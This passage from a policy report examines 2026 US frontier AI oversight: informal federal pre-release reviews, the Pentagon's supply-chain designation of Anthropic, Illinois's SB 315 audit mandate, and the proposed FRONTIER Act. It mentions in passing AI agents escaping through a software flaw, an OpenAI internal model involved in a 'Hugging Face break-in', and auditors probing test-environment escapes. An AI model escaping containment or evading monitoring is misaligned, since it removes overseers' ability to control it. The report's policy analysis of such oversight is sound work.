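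The administration then drew up a framework, which was supposed to be voluntary, for reviewing advanced models before release. But by August, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the administration was regularly preventing releases without specifying its criteria. A company can find it hard to refuse a request from a government that buys its products and controls its exports, so a review system with no formal power to block releases may still block them in practice.

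Semafor reported that officials briefed a handful of companies on the review framework that month and told them that the government would not publish it but would hold a public event to promote it. Companies not invited to the briefing had to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing its terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

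Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, companies could train models to pass them and criminals could learn from them. But neither risk applies to the basic rules, such as which models the government wants to review, how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it. Publishing those rules would let smaller developers prepare.

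By early December the White House still relied on voluntary reviews and on the Accord that six companies had signed in September, and the bills that would make testing or incident reporting compulsory had not passed. One draft would give CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The National Security Agency's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic suspend their cryptography research suggests that important decisions are still made in private conversations.

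It is also unclear how long the state laws will last. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge some of them. The states have partly prepared for this. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet certain duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. Such a standard could therefore replace much of the state paperwork without the federal government having to challenge the state laws.

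Congress could override state AI rules with something weaker. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which the head of a technology industry association called for one national standard, arguing that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

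### Expertise and leaks

Few governments have enough people who can judge a frontier model, though the British institute does. CAISI has had trouble even choosing a director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, was reportedly about to take the job when the Commerce Department changed its mind while he was completing his initial paperwork. The job reportedly went to Chris Fall, who used to run the Energy Department's science office. Fall knows how to manage government science, but Burns would have brought experience from inside the companies that CAISI tests.

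California has begun to hire specialists. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services. But another of the report's writers has moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

Leaks are a more manageable problem. A state office that receives a few short incident reports a year holds much less sensitive material than the company that wrote them, and SB 53 lets only staff with a specific need to know see reports on internal use. Government testers are a greater risk, because they may know of working jailbreaks or the abilities of unreleased models. Companies leak too, and Transformer criticised Anthropic's security after a leak involving Mythos.

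Too much secrecy can also do harm. If one developer reports that its agents escaped through a flaw in common software, its competitors need to know quickly, but SB 53 doesn't let officials warn them directly. The Institute for Law & AI proposes allowing confidential alerts to other developers at risk. States also need a safe way to exchange reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York use a platform that financial regulators already share.

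### Political leverage and the Pentagon dispute

A government that examines a company may also want something from it. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contract allowing it to use Claude for "all lawful use". Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that he intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.

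On 3 March the department formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic didn't dispute the government's right to stop buying Claude, and it offered to help the department switch suppliers. But it objected to the label, which it associates with malicious actors, and went to court.

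The department had relied on two laws, and two courts reached different results:

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law from 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Ruling | The designation was unlawful, and was retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government | The designation stands, by two votes to one |

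The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive, but the two judges in the majority thought the 2018 law didn't require one. The law covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. The judges reasoned that "manipulate" in its ordinary sense can just mean to control something skilfully, and that Anthropic controls what Claude will do.

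The government has a serious argument that a supplier's motive matters little. An army that relies on a model needs to know that the supplier won't restrict it during an operation, whether out of hostility or principle. Congress also replaced "a malicious actor" in an earlier version of the definition with "any person", so a court could reasonably conclude that motive no longer mattered. As further safeguards, the law requires the department to find that the risk is significant and that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security.

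The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that the majority's reading covers a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Institute for Law & AI makes the same case in more detail in an article supporting a rehearing. Congress passed the law after warnings about companies such as Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei, and the hearings dealt with people who secretly compromise products. Anthropic, by contrast, had written its limits into contracts and discussed them in public. Under the majority's definition, a software company that stopped updating an old program could also be "manipulating" it.

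The dissent's reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, though the majority's follows from a possible meaning of the law's wording. The government didn't need the designation to protect itself from unwanted restrictions, because it could have ended the contract and bought another model. In October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the ruling still stood.

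The dispute was about a contract, and nothing in the rulings suggests that the Pentagon misused the results of a safety test. But if officials can exclude a company for openly limiting its product, a developer may hesitate to show other officials its weaknesses or to refuse a "voluntary" review. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos after the designation, which adds to the uncertainty. Developers would trust testers more readily if the law separated testers from the departments that buy AI, limited what testers could pass on, and let companies appeal to a court.

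## Laws that require independent audits, enacted and proposed

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but doesn't require an independent audit of whether they do. Illinois became the first state to require one when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the state enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers.

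### What Illinois requires

SB 315 covers the same large developers as SB 53, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that passes the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to hire one.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor.

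Auditors have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but AI auditors are still writing theirs, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both satisfy the law. Auditors check compliance with the section of the Act on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and truthful statements. That section also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so auditors have to check whether they do. The audit doesn't cover the rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

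The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes or copies. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct use of the models. An auditor who wanted interviews, which Chiodo considers the most important evidence, would have to persuade the company to allow them or argue that "materials" includes them.

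In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The report also names the people who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor signs it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer has to describe and justify its redactions, but the Act gives neither office a right to the full version, so officials who doubt a justification can't check it against the full text.

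The attorney general can sue a developer for failing to commission an audit, publish the report or follow its own framework, but an unfavourable report alone carries no penalty. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An AAL-2 audit would probably cost at least $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than the audit would have cost.

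SB 315 doesn't let the state stop a model because of an audit. Large developers may not operate frontier models in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

### What other states have enacted

The Illinois audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California's SB 53 only requires a large developer to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, even if it used none.

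California passed two laws about auditors in 2026, described in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813, which began as a version of Fathom's plan for voluntary certification, calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verifiers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

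California is regulating AI auditors, although its laws don't yet require anyone to hire them. Illinois has required companies to hire auditors before the profession has agreed on standards. If California's working groups finish before 2028, Illinois auditors could treat the California standards as best practice.

### Keeping a promise and making a good one

Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its framework, but they won't judge whether following it would make the company's models acceptably safe.

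Suppose a company commits in its framework to testing every new model's hacking ability in an isolated environment before using the model internally. A compliance auditor would compare the test dates with the dates of first use and confirm that staff used the isolated environment. The company would pass even if a capable model could easily escape. Someone judging adequacy would address the questions that mattered in the Hugging Face break-in by trying to find a way out of the environment and asking who was monitoring the test and what they would do if an alarm sounded.

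Compliance is mostly a matter of fact, so competent auditors should usually agree about it, and they don't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. However, a company can make a compliance audit easier to pass by promising less. Nobody can show that a developer broke a promise to test "where appropriate", for example. Because SB 315 penalises broken promises and makes deviations public, a cautious company lawyer would advise making fewer and vaguer promises.

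Judging adequacy avoids that problem but requires answering a question on which experts disagree. If private assessors answer it themselves, they make the kind of decision that Hadfield and Clark wanted to leave to elected governments. A legislature can partly solve this by having officials set minimum standards for frameworks, so that a company can't pass a compliance audit with an empty document.

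### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal combines all three approaches. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would undergo annual compliance audits, and the very largest would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

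To be in either group, a developer must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For very large developers, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. OpenAI would almost certainly be in the top group. A laboratory that spent $5 billion a year on research but had no revenue would be in neither, because a developer has to pass both financial thresholds. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so couldn't add a company that had learned to train dangerous models cheaply.

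The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois wording but would make one important improvement by giving the auditor timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems", which clearly includes interviews.

The adequacy assessment would work as follows:

1. The developer hires an independent verification organisation that holds a federal licence. To get one, the organisation has to show that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for assessing developers.
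2. The organisation monitors the developer continuously, including its internal use of models. At least every six months, it sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first.
3. Within 14 days, the developer tells the organisation how it will correct any faults. The organisation has a week to say whether that is enough, and the Under Secretary receives its opinion.
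4. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report. Federal officials can see the full version and have the Under Secretary review redactions they consider too broad.

The organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That gives it a reason to report the faults it finds. It would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The immunity doesn't extend to the developer, so an approved company would still have to pay for harm it caused, unlike under a scheme that protects certified developers from lawsuits.

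The bill's test of adequacy is surprisingly lenient. Precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause, a simple version of the test is

B > pL.

A model with $50 billion in expected benefits would pass the test even if it had a 4% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $40 billion. The test also doesn't consider whether the developer could cheaply reduce the risk further. Suppose a model has $500 million in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million, so the model passes, even if a $40 million precaution would remove the risk entirely. The Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements by regulation,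 and would need to do so to prevent these results.

### How the bill would be enforced

A developer that broke the audit and assessment rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, and so could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports. A court order could matter more than the fines, because if a company's framework promised not to release a model without certain safeguards, a judge could hold the company to it.

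A failed adequacy assessment wouldn't automatically stop a model. The bill would make a developer explain what it will do about recommended corrections. It wouldn't require the developer to make them, although regulations could. If the verification organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. An initial order lasts at most 45 days. Later orders last 90 days and can be renewed, but only if the Secretary again finds that the risk exists. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

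Companies could demand a hearing and challenge a final order in court. The Secretary would have to give written reasons and publish final orders, with redactions. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In at least some cases, developers would then get decisions they could read and challenge, instead of the informal blocking they have faced since the summer.

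The emergency power could be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a very serious incident, and an imminent one as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Read literally, these definitions require the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. Courts would probably have to decide whether Congress meant that.

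### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws had been right while the dangers were uncertain but were no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs. Under his proposal, a qualified outside tester would have to examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This power would be limited to those four dangers, with protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

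Amodei's plan is better suited to a dangerous product, because the government could act on an unacceptable risk without having to show that it was imminent. The FRONTIER Act is better suited to a dangerous company, because the bill's emergency orders could restrict a model's internal use. Blocking a release would have done nothing about the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI never meant to release. The comparison with aviation also assumes that testers know what a safe model looks like, but AI testers have little that compares with aircraft inspectors' long experience of how aircraft fail.

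Anthropic later shared a draft bill with Congress, and it leaked. thezvi describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would have been better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, said it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. He also thought some of its language was meant to stop states from blocking dangerous models.

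Amodei replied publicly and, by thezvi's account, agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. He also pointed out that he had called for a power to block releases in June, when the idea was still barely respectable, and that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when that was politically risky. Both points are fair, but they don't answer Calvin's objection, because a company can sincerely support a power to block models in an essay and then propose a version that officials could hardly ever use.

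| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: adequacy assessment | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | As for the compliance audit, but with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending | Developers of models above a computing threshold |
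| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations | Left open |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the Act's framework and transparency rules | Compliance with the developer's framework | Whether precautions keep catastrophic risk acceptable | The model's risk in four areas |
| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report, with official review of disputed redactions | Not specified |
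| Whether failure can stop a model | No | Only through a court order to follow the framework | Only if the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, if the government finds the risk unacceptable |

Both the Illinois law and the federal bill let developers choose their auditors. Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. His organisation, AVERI, nevertheless endorsed the Illinois bill.

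### Support and opposition

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers the company backed the federal bill's requirement that an independent organisation judge whether a developer's precautions are sufficient. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal audit mandate, though it hasn't endorsed the whole bill. The requirement would place new demands on OpenAI. A licensed assessor could request access to any staff, records and systems reasonably necessary for the work, while the company's current outside assessors can't read its Slack messages. But a compulsory scheme would place the same demands on OpenAI's competitors.

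The Trump administration has generally preferred voluntary measures, such as the White House Accord. In February it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, and the bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One serious argument for waiting is that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and against which standards, as Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said at a debate on 1 December, Keith reports. Another is that voluntary agreements can go further than the law. Anthropic gives METR's six evaluators much more access than SB 315 would guarantee an auditor, and a company might cut access back to the legal minimum once a law sets one.

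But careless companies can decline voluntary audits, and legislators can address Schruers's objection by phasing in compulsory ones. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since developers wouldn't need an adequacy assessment until at least a year after the first licensed organisation had room for a client. If too few organisations qualified, the most important part of the Act might never take effect. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether there were enough licensed organisations and how independent they were.

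Other critics think audits are too weak. Joseph Miller, the founder of PauseAI UK, which wants to slow AI development, told CBS that companies probably won't take strong enough measures unless the government leads. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. These critics are right about Illinois. A developer there could train a model, use it internally and retire it between annual audits, and the state could do little more than impose a fine after a bad report. The objection is weaker against the federal bill, which provides for continuous monitoring and emergency orders.

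### Federal law and the states

The FRONTIER Act would provide for federal audits but also pre-empt, or override, some state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, apply general laws and set rules for their own purchases.

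The ban has no expiry date. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier version, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Less than two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year provision, warning that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state measures.

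Supporters want a single rulebook. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, said the July bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure rests on the trade group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes, and covers state AI laws in general. For frontier developers, the patchwork is small so far, with similar laws in three states, only one of which requires audits. Schruers's examples of conflicting rules were mostly about age verification and online safety, which the FRONTIER Act would largely leave to the states.

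Illinois would lose little if the federal bill passed unchanged, because the bill's compliance audit is so similar to the state's own. SB 315 already lets developers comply through federal rules, provided that those rules require equivalent audits. The federal bill would also make any loss of control of a frontier model a reportable incident, even if no one was hurt, which is broader than the state laws. The greater drawback is that if the federal rules later proved inadequate, states couldn't strengthen them, and everyone would have to wait for Congress to act.

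Trahan has since moved towards the states' position. On 19 November she released an outline in which federal law would be a floor, overriding only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. They also report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. A floor would let states respond to new dangers but give companies much less of the uniformity they want. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws were weaker, which would be hard for a law that required more frequent audits but gave auditors less access.

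The administration has also tried to restrain the states without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

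In early December H.R. 9925 had still not passed, and Trahan had not published the full text of her revision. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the prospects of a floor, but the bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. At the December debate, Butler didn't expect a comprehensive AI bill to become law within a year, and the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia wasn't confident that one would. Fiefia said that Utah was considering whether to require audits itself and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors.
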